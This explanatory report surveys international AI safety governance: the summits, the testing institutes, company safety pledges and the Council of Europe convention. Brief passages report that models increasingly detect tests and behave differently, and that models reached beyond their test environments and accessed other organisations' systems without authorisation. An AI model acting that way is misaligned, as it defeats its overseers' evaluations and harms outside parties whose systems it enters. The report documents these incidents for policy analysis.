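Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The word "safe" therefore returns, but it refers to how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, is in charge of shaping the agenda, which the organisers have left open to new developments. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on its political outcomes. The United Arab Emirates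 will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

On 9 November 2026, before the Geneva summit, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed a new text in Paris, outside the summit series. France published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The countries were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies.

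The signatories returned to the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul, naming misuse, misalignment and loss of control as risks. They used "commit" where the Bletchley governments had used "resolve". They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. An outsider could check whether they have done this, which is not true of anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but the text sets no date for it. The signatories also committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but left open whether these need a new mechanism for cooperation.

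Neither the United States nor China signed. Governments have persuaded both countries to sign some declarations and have included specific safety promises in others, but no declaration since Bletchley has had both a strong warning and the two countries' signatures. Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

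### The British, American and Australian institutes

The summits also left behind government bodies that test AI models. The British government told Parliament in its account of Bletchley that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, to build public-sector expertise in safety testing and research. The institute grew out of a taskforce that Britain had set up earlier in 2023. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech.

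The institute puts its funding at about £66 million a year, and by late 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Such tests can uncover weaknesses while the developer still has time to fix them.

Access depends on the developers' consent. The British institute has no legal power to demand a model, inspect its inner workings or delay its release, so a company can hand over a model a few days before launch, or withhold it, without breaking any law. The EU's AI Office is the main exception among comparable bodies, because the AI Act allows it to require access to general-purpose models for evaluation. Companies may share more with a body that cannot fine them, but voluntary access works badly when a developer has something to hide, which is the case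 that matters most.

The American institute shows how quickly a government can weaken one of these bodies. The Biden administration announced it during the Bletchley summit. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director, hired in April 2026, lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

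Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could be right, but outsiders will have trouble telling as long as the center publishes nothing.

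Australia made the same promises as Britain and the United States but has no leading AI developer of its own. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Seoul texts in 2024, but did not announce an AI safety institute until November 2025, with work to begin in early 2026. The government committed A$29.9 million to the institute, or roughly £15 million. Even if the institute spent all of that in one year, its budget would be less than a quarter of its British counterpart's.

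| | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2023 | November 2025 |
| Official funding figure | About £66 million a year | A$29.9 million in total (roughly £15 million) |
| Main task | Testing frontier models and research on severe risks | Monitoring and testing AI, and advising ministers and regulators |
| Power to compel access to models | None | None |

A budget of that size cannot support a full testing programme for every new frontier model, and Australia would gain little by repeating Britain's work. A small institute is more useful interpreting other countries' results and telling its own regulators where the law falls short. That depends on the larger institutes sharing what they find, so Australia has more to lose than Britain if the United States withholds its findings.

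### The network and its change of name

To share results, the ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) as an annex to their declaration. They affirmed the importance of coordinating their work on AI safety science. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that they also agreed to launch an international network of institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. Several members, including Australia, did not yet have an institute.

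For the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out a joint test on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This would be a problem for a treaty that required models to pass a test. If two governments tested the same model and got different scores, the developer could cite the better one, and neither government could show that the other had broken the treaty.

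In December 2025, Britain took over as coordinator and the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the words "safety" and "institutes". The new name suited an American administration that disliked the term "AI safety", and it probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member. It also describes the network's technical work fairly well. The signatories of the November 2026 text in Paris recognised the network's role in making evaluation results more comparable between countries. However, China has never been a member, so any common method the network develops will come from one side of the main rivalry in AI.

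### The International AI Safety Report

China does take part in the International AI Safety Report, the other lasting product of Bletchley. Britain commissioned it at the summit, originally as a "State of the Science" report, from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and another in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to each full edition, and a panel with members from some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations advises them.

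The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work. It does not recommend policies, which helps it keep the support of governments with very different policies. It also sets out where experts disagree, for instance over how likely a loss of control is. The report fits the part of the Bletchley agenda on shared scientific understanding more closely than anything else governments have done.

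The 2026 edition also warns that models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to behave differently when they do. A clean result from an institute's pre-release tests may therefore be weaker evidence that a model is safe than it used to be.

A report of this kind has limited authority over governments. The United States supported the first full edition but declined to back the second. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel with a mandate from all its members, which may give the panel's findings more political weight. Bengio's team, however, started almost two years earlier and did not need a General Assembly vote to begin.

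### Whether the declaration changed anything

Critics of the Bletchley Declaration can point out that it required no government to change a law. The rules that now bind frontier developers in Europe come from the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. President Biden ordered reporting requirements for large models two days before the declaration, and President Trump revoked them in January 2025 without breaching anything the United States had agreed to at Bletchley. In the critics' view, the summits let leaders appear to address a danger while the companies carried on as before.

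Defenders reply that the summits produced institutions that have outlasted the leaders who created them. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted Bletchley, lost office in July 2024, but his successor's government kept the institute and its testing work. Governments now employ people who can examine frontier models independently, which hardly any governments could do before 2023.

The declaration's share of the credit for this is debatable. Britain announced its institute a week before the summit, and the American one belonged to a wider programme that the White House had prepared for months. The declaration does not mention institutes. Quite possibly both governments would have created them anyway, and the summit only determined when. The case for crediting the declaration is stronger for Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, which set up or designated institutes in 2024, after the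 idea had spread through the summits. It is strongest for the network and Bengio's report, joint projects that needed several governments to agree, because the Bletchley governments had expressly resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

Governments have cooperated on the scientific half of the agenda, which required none of them to give up control over a company or a technology. On policy they went separate ways, as the declaration allowed, and dropped the one attempt to agree on thresholds. The scientific work would still be useful to an accord, since inspectors need tests and negotiators need a common account of the risks. But no treaty protects this work, so a government can close its institute, leave the network or stop publishing its findings at any time, and the American center has already stopped publishing.

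## Safety pledges made by AI companies to governments

Governments have also asked AI companies for safety promises. The four main sets are the White House commitments of 2023, a code of conduct that the G7 published the same year, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. None is a treaty, although the last is called an accord, and a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under any of them. But they set stricter expectations for developers than the summit declarations did, and lawmakers have since made some of the same measures compulsory.

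| | What companies promise | Who joined | Deadline | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight measures on testing, security and public trust | 16 companies | None | Whatever companies choose to publish |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Eleven measures on risk management, security and reporting | No formal sign-up | None | Companies' answers to an OECD questionnaire |
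| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A published safety framework, and no release of models whose risk stays too high | 16 companies, later 20 | February 2025 for the framework | Whether a framework exists and what it contains |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Four layers of control and audit | Six companies | None | Very little, since reports go to the company's own board |

### The White House commitments of 2023

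President Biden's White House obtained its commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
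- protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy in order to run the model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any released when the companies signed it. In September the White House changed the criterion to models more powerful than each company's own best model. Companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set no deadline and did not arrange for anyone to monitor compliance. The promises outlasted Biden's executive order on AI.

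In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the companies' eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

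The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the earlier group's existing practices better.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the lower figure fits the individual scores.) A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures private, and only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. Some of the high scores are also doubtful. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking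 AI-generated audio and images, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that generate either.

The scores do not measure whether the promises changed anything. A company that had tested its models for years scored as well as one that started testing because of the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require a progress report, for instance after six months, which would at least show what each company claims to have changed.

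### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 published its code in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process, a series of talks on AI that began under Japan's presidency. Its eleven commitments include managing risks, protecting data, securing model weights and reporting publicly. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have not signed the code as they signed the White House commitments, so outsiders have no list of companies to hold to it.

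The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The answers make companies' practices easier to compare, but taking part is voluntary, and careless developers have less reason than others to do so.

### The Seoul commitments: thresholds and a promise to stop

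The Seoul commitments are the most demanding of the four because they include a promise to stop. Sixteen companies made them in May 2024, most of them American. The others included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The official list, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained more names in February 2025, and the total reached 20. MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese companies.

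Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks. The text of the commitments, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out a procedure with four steps:

1. **Set thresholds.** The company decides in advance at what point a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It explains how it chose the threshold and gives specific examples.
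2. **Assess the model.** The company tests the model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also monitors how close the model is to the threshold.
3. **Apply mitigations.** These can include changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from theft.
4. **Continue or stop.** The company goes on only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, it must "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

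Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and its tests show that a new model can. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that blocks them, and hires chemists to try to get around both. If the chemists keep succeeding and the company has no better safeguard, releasing the model would break its pledge.

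This procedure is weak because the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. It could technically keep its promise by setting a threshold that no model will reach for years. Common thresholds set by governments would have limited this freedom, but governments set none. In setting thresholds, companies committed only to taking advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

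Companies agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments are party to. If a future accord sets thresholds, companies based in the states that join it will already have promised to align theirs with it.

### Which companies published a framework

The only Seoul promise with a date was to publish the framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, a deadline the UK government stressed when it announced the commitments. It was also the easiest to keep, since a company only had to write and publish a document.

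*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed in December 2025 that 12 of the 20 companies had published a safety policy. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework only for AI that runs on devices such as phones. The total was also 12 in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

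*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also finds that eight companies failed to comply, including all three Chinese signatories. The other five are American, French, Emirati and South Korean, so the problem is not specific to China. But the 12 companies that complied included most of the leading Western developers, whose models were the main concern at the time.

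### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

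These low scores depend on a very strict standard, which the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop. Frontier developers have had only a few years to learn from, compared with aviation's decades of accidents. A more useful comparison is with what the companies have already shown to be possible. A framework combining the best provision from any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

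The frameworks are strongest on who decides whether to release a model, where ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent. They are much weaker on thresholds, which the Seoul procedure depends on. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a pause, whereas the Seoul text commits it to stopping. No framework commits the company to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

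A framework only states what a company intends to do, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 have promised outside reviews of their compliance. But Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic's reviews cover only whether it follows its procedures, so a reviewer could approve a well-documented decision to release a dangerous model.

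### Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The company called it a first-of-its-kind commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic has revised the policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by November.

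Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The news site Semafor gave the company's motive in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

There is a serious argument for such a condition. If one developer pauses and a less careful rival releases an equally capable model a month later, the public is no safer and the careful developer has lost influence over the technology. But every company can make this argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that companies could collectively weaken standards by measuring risk relative to competitors.

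Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise is debatable. The commitment not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for competition. However, the same text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publicly explain why, and no body has the authority to decide which passage prevails. A treaty could name one. It could also address the concern about competition by requiring every leading developer to pause, so that none would be put at a disadvantage.

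### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI, so the title does not limit the accord to machines that surpass humans.

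The accord followed several embarrassing incidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control and audit, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

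1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work as intended.
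4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model broke out of a test and entered another company's network, the controls should detect it. The internal team should find out why the controls did not prevent it, the outside auditor should test the repair, and the directors should hear about the incident from someone other than the managers responsible.

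The accord is stronger on independent checks than the Seoul commitments, under which companies need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved. But the accord has no thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model. None of its four layers requires a company to publish anything, and it sets no deadline for creating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

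The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 suggest that most of the six companies will have to change how they work if they carry out the pledge. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI scored zero on internal audit. On oversight by a board committee, OpenAI scored 90 per cent, Anthropic 25 per cent and the other four 10 per cent or less. Some companies may have done more in practice than they had written down.

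Much depends on the auditors, but the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence means. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, limit the audit to the safest subjects and advertise the favourable result. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the objection is correct. Financial auditors work under detailed rules on conflicts of interest because their clients pay them, and AI companies will pay their auditors too.

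The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill the gap. However, competitors that meet to agree on how they develop products risk breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies may therefore need legislators' help to regulate themselves.

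### The arguments over self-regulation

The main arguments for voluntary pledges are speed and flexibility. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model. Under a pledge, companies can try different methods and drop those that fail, whereas a statute might lock in a poor one. Wang and colleagues point out that pledges can also bring companies under similar expectations in countries with very different legal systems. The Chinese company Zhipu accepted the Seoul commitments, although China's government endorsed neither of the summit's texts. Once one company adopts a measure, its rivals also find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical.

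Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the 2026 accord by arguing that multiple layers of audit should give people more confidence in the technology. Good audits should do that, but Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing, which might weaken demand for a law.

Companies' record so far mostly supports the critics. Eight of 20 failed to keep a promise that required little more than writing a document. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release, but three of them had not given Britain's institute the agreed access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul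 agreements "speak for themselves". Withholding a finished model could cost a company billions, and there is little reason to expect companies to be more reliable about that than about easier promises.

This does not prove that laws would work better. Wang and colleagues note that most AI rules of either kind are too recent to compare their results. The better-scoring companies also show that some developers will do a good deal voluntarily, but pledges have the least effect on the companies that most need them.

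### From pledges to domestic law

Lawmakers have adopted parts of these pledges. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which was the central promise at Seoul.

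SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines make a company's promises enforceable in court, but they also give its lawyers a reason to make those promises vaguer, since a breach of "may consider" is hard to prove. The EU's code is less exposed to this problem because it specifies what a framework has to cover.

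Illinois goes beyond publication by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. The 2026 accord also promises audits, but its signatories, unlike developers covered by the Illinois law, can withdraw at any time. The law firm attributes the recent wave of state laws to more powerful models and breaches by AI agents, which suggests that Illinois legislators were responding to the same dangers as the accord rather than copying a pledge.

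In October 2026, California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which addresses part of Desai's objection. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management, stronger corporate governance and independent evaluation nationwide. The companies that signed the accord agreed that it "may make sense" to write the four layers into law as the technology develops, but they did not ask for a law like the FRONTIER Act.

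## What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Unlike summit declarations and company pledges, it will bind the states that ratify it once it enters into force. It requires governments to ensure that AI is used in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its rules apply fully to public authorities, but each party decides how to deal with private companies. It exempts most research and development, the stage at which companies create frontier models.

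### From two expert committees to a treaty

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, took up the idea of a legal framework for AI in May 2019. That September it set up an expert group, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, to study whether one was feasible. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the group proposed a framework convention as one option in its December 2020 study and gave three arguments for it: detailed duties might be premature, states would accept general ones more readily, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

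A second body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, drafted the text between June 2022 and March 2024, according to EU Monitor, a website that tracks EU legislation. The EU, 68 representatives of civil society and industry, and eleven non-member states also took part, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Seven of the non-member states were from the Americas: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina. The other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

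The early drafts were stricter. The first, published in June 2022, applied to public and private bodies alike. It gave people specific rights to see records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. It also sorted systems by risk and provided for bans on those that posed an unacceptable risk. Negotiators dropped the risk levels early on, and in their draft of July 2023 they removed the direct rules for companies and the specific rights. The final convention still requires governments to "seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with AI, but human review appears only in the explanatory report, as an example of a safeguard.

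Stoyanova cites the view that involving states such as the United States weakened the safeguards and led to the exclusion of civil society. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because the Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, as it does for its other treaties.

### General duties and seven principles

Under Article 1, the convention aims for activities throughout the lifecycle of AI systems to be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The lifecycle runs from design and data collection through testing and use to retirement.

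Each party has to apply to AI the human rights it already recognises, so a state that must protect privacy when police officers search a home must also protect it when they use facial recognition. The drafters did not intend to create new rights. Many articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so an existing law may be enough. The explanatory report also accepts non-binding guidance as a measure.

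Articles 4 and 5 contain two general duties, to protect human rights and to protect democratic institutions and processes, including the courts and public debate. Seven principles follow:

- human dignity and individual autonomy;
- transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content;
- accountability and responsibility for harm;
- equality and non-discrimination;
- privacy and the protection of personal data;
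- reliability;
- safe innovation, meaning that developers can test systems in controlled environments under official supervision.

The wording becomes weaker toward the end of the list. Parties must have measures "to ensure" accountability, but need only take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and Article 13 just calls on them to enable supervised testing. Reliability is the principle closest to AI safety because it includes robustness, safety and security, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report.

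### Remedies, risk management and bans

Article 14 is for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Parties must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, and that this information is shared with the bodies authorised to see it. Where appropriate, the people affected must also receive it, in enough detail to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for cases in which a system significantly affects someone's rights. Each party decides what counts as a significant effect.

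Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and probable the harm is, and must apply repeatedly over a system's life. They must also require testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate".

The article's last paragraph requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is much weaker than the bans in the first draft, because each government decides which uses are incompatible and could comply by considering a ban and rejecting it.

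### A conference without enforcement powers

Representatives of the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that, describing what it has done about AI in both the public and private sectors. The Conference will decide the format of the reports. The convention sets no schedule for meetings. The Council of Europe's Secretary General calls a meeting when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests one.

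The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the convention, which parties should consider in good faith. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice, but it does not give any court jurisdiction over the dispute. A party can leave at any time, without giving a reason, on a little over three months' notice.

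Most supervision will therefore be national. Under Article 26, each party must set up or designate at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. A data protection authority could do this. The explanatory report also allows oversight units inside government bodies, so the standard of independence is fairly loose. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the convention would score high on obligation once in force, but low on precision and delegation.

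### How each party deals with private companies

Article 3 divides AI activities by who carries them out. Under paragraph 1(a), parties must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's parking enforcement.

Paragraph 1(b) covers the activities of all other private actors, including nearly everything that frontier developers do. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from these activities in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. It can change the declaration at any time.

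The duty to address private risks is binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties can fulfil it through voluntary measures. A government could therefore cite commitments like those made in Seoul as its way of implementing the treaty. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, because even a party that chooses the first has wide discretion over what its national law requires of companies.

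By 23 October 2026, only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had made declarations about private actors, according to the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl.

| | Date | Choice | Means named in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024, on signing | Apply the convention's principles and obligations | None |
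| Ukraine | May 2025, on signing | Take other appropriate measures | None |
| EU | May 2026, on ratifying | Apply the convention's principles and obligations | The AI Act, with other EU law where relevant |

Norway made the most direct commitment but did not say which laws it would use. Ukraine kept the most freedom. The EU's declaration is the easiest to check because it names an existing law. It covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU and does not mention training.

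The AI Act sets much stricter requirements for frontier models than the convention does. It requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to test them adversarially, and it allows the EU's AI Office to fine developers that do not comply. Because the convention has no separate rules for such models, the EU would probably not breach it by repealing these duties and keeping the rest of the Act. A country outside the EU could also join the convention without adopting similar duties.

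The convention allows only one reservation, which is for federal states. If a federal state makes it, the convention applies to its central government, but its constituent states are only encouraged to carry out the provisions that fall under their own powers. This could matter in the United States, where California and other states have written some of the strictest rules for frontier AI developers.

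### National security, defence and research

The convention has three exemptions, one of which covers all matters of national defence. The wording of that exemption comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work.

The national security exemption is slightly narrower. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. These activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The convention still applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If an intelligence service and a tax office use the same model, the exemption covers only the intelligence service's use.

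The research exemption matters most for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless they are tested in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even for exempt research, parties are called on to enable supervised testing and must exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that emerge. Once a system from exempt research is made available, it must in principle comply with the convention, and the explanatory report extends this requirement to the system's design and development.

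### One model in a benefits office and in a laboratory

If a welfare agency uses a frontier model to decide who receives disability benefits, Article 3(1)(a) covers the agency and any contractor that runs the system for it. The explanatory report mentions welfare benefits as an area where AI could harm human rights.

Before launch, the state's measures under Article 16 should lead the agency to assess what could go wrong, such as the model wrongly rejecting people with rare conditions. If the state considered testing appropriate, the agency would test the model on past cases and record the results. The articles on equality, privacy and the rights of persons with disabilities would also apply.

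If claimants apply through a chatbot, the agency would probably have to tell them that the chatbot is not a person. Someone whose claim the model rejects should get enough information to contest the decision and be able to complain to an authority. The safeguards could include a review by a trained official with the power to overrule the model. The national oversight body could investigate, and the government would describe its measures in its next report to the Conference.

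The convention's duty to provide enough information to contest a decision applies only if an AI system made or "substantially informed" the decision. Each party to the convention defines that phrase, consistently with human rights law. An agency might therefore have an official sign every decision and argue that the system only gave advice, but this argument would be weak if officials approved nearly everything the system suggested. A person contesting a decision would also need a national law to rely on, because the convention places its duties on states.

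Now take the same model a year earlier, when a private laboratory was training it at its own expense, with no government contract. Few duties apply before release:

| Duty | Agency decides benefits with the model | Laboratory trains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks (Article 16) | Applies | Falls away |
| Test before first use (Article 16) | Applies where appropriate | Falls away until release |
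| Inform affected people and hear complaints (Article 14) | Applies if the effect on rights is significant | Falls away |
| Provide safeguards such as human review (Article 15) | Applies if the effect on rights is significant | Falls away |
| Exchange information on risks between states (Article 25) | Applies as appropriate | Applies as appropriate |

Some duties would apply again if the laboratory's tests could interfere with human rights. Testing the model on real benefit claims would probably qualify. A test might also qualify if the model could break into outside computers and expose personal data, which incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 suggest is possible. The laboratory would still be a private actor under Article 3(1)(b), so its obligations would depend on its government's declaration and national law.

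The convention is less clear about a model that the laboratory uses for its own research but never releases. It does not define "made available for use", and a company could argue that internal use does not count. Yet a model could escape its developer's control or be stolen before any customer had access to it.

Selling the model to the agency would not necessarily bring the model's training under the stricter rules for public authorities. Stoyanova expects disputes over when a company acts on a public authority's behalf. A laboratory that sells the same model to thousands of customers probably did not train it on the agency's behalf. But the agency could insist on seeing the laboratory's test results before buying.

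### Whether it is an AI safety treaty

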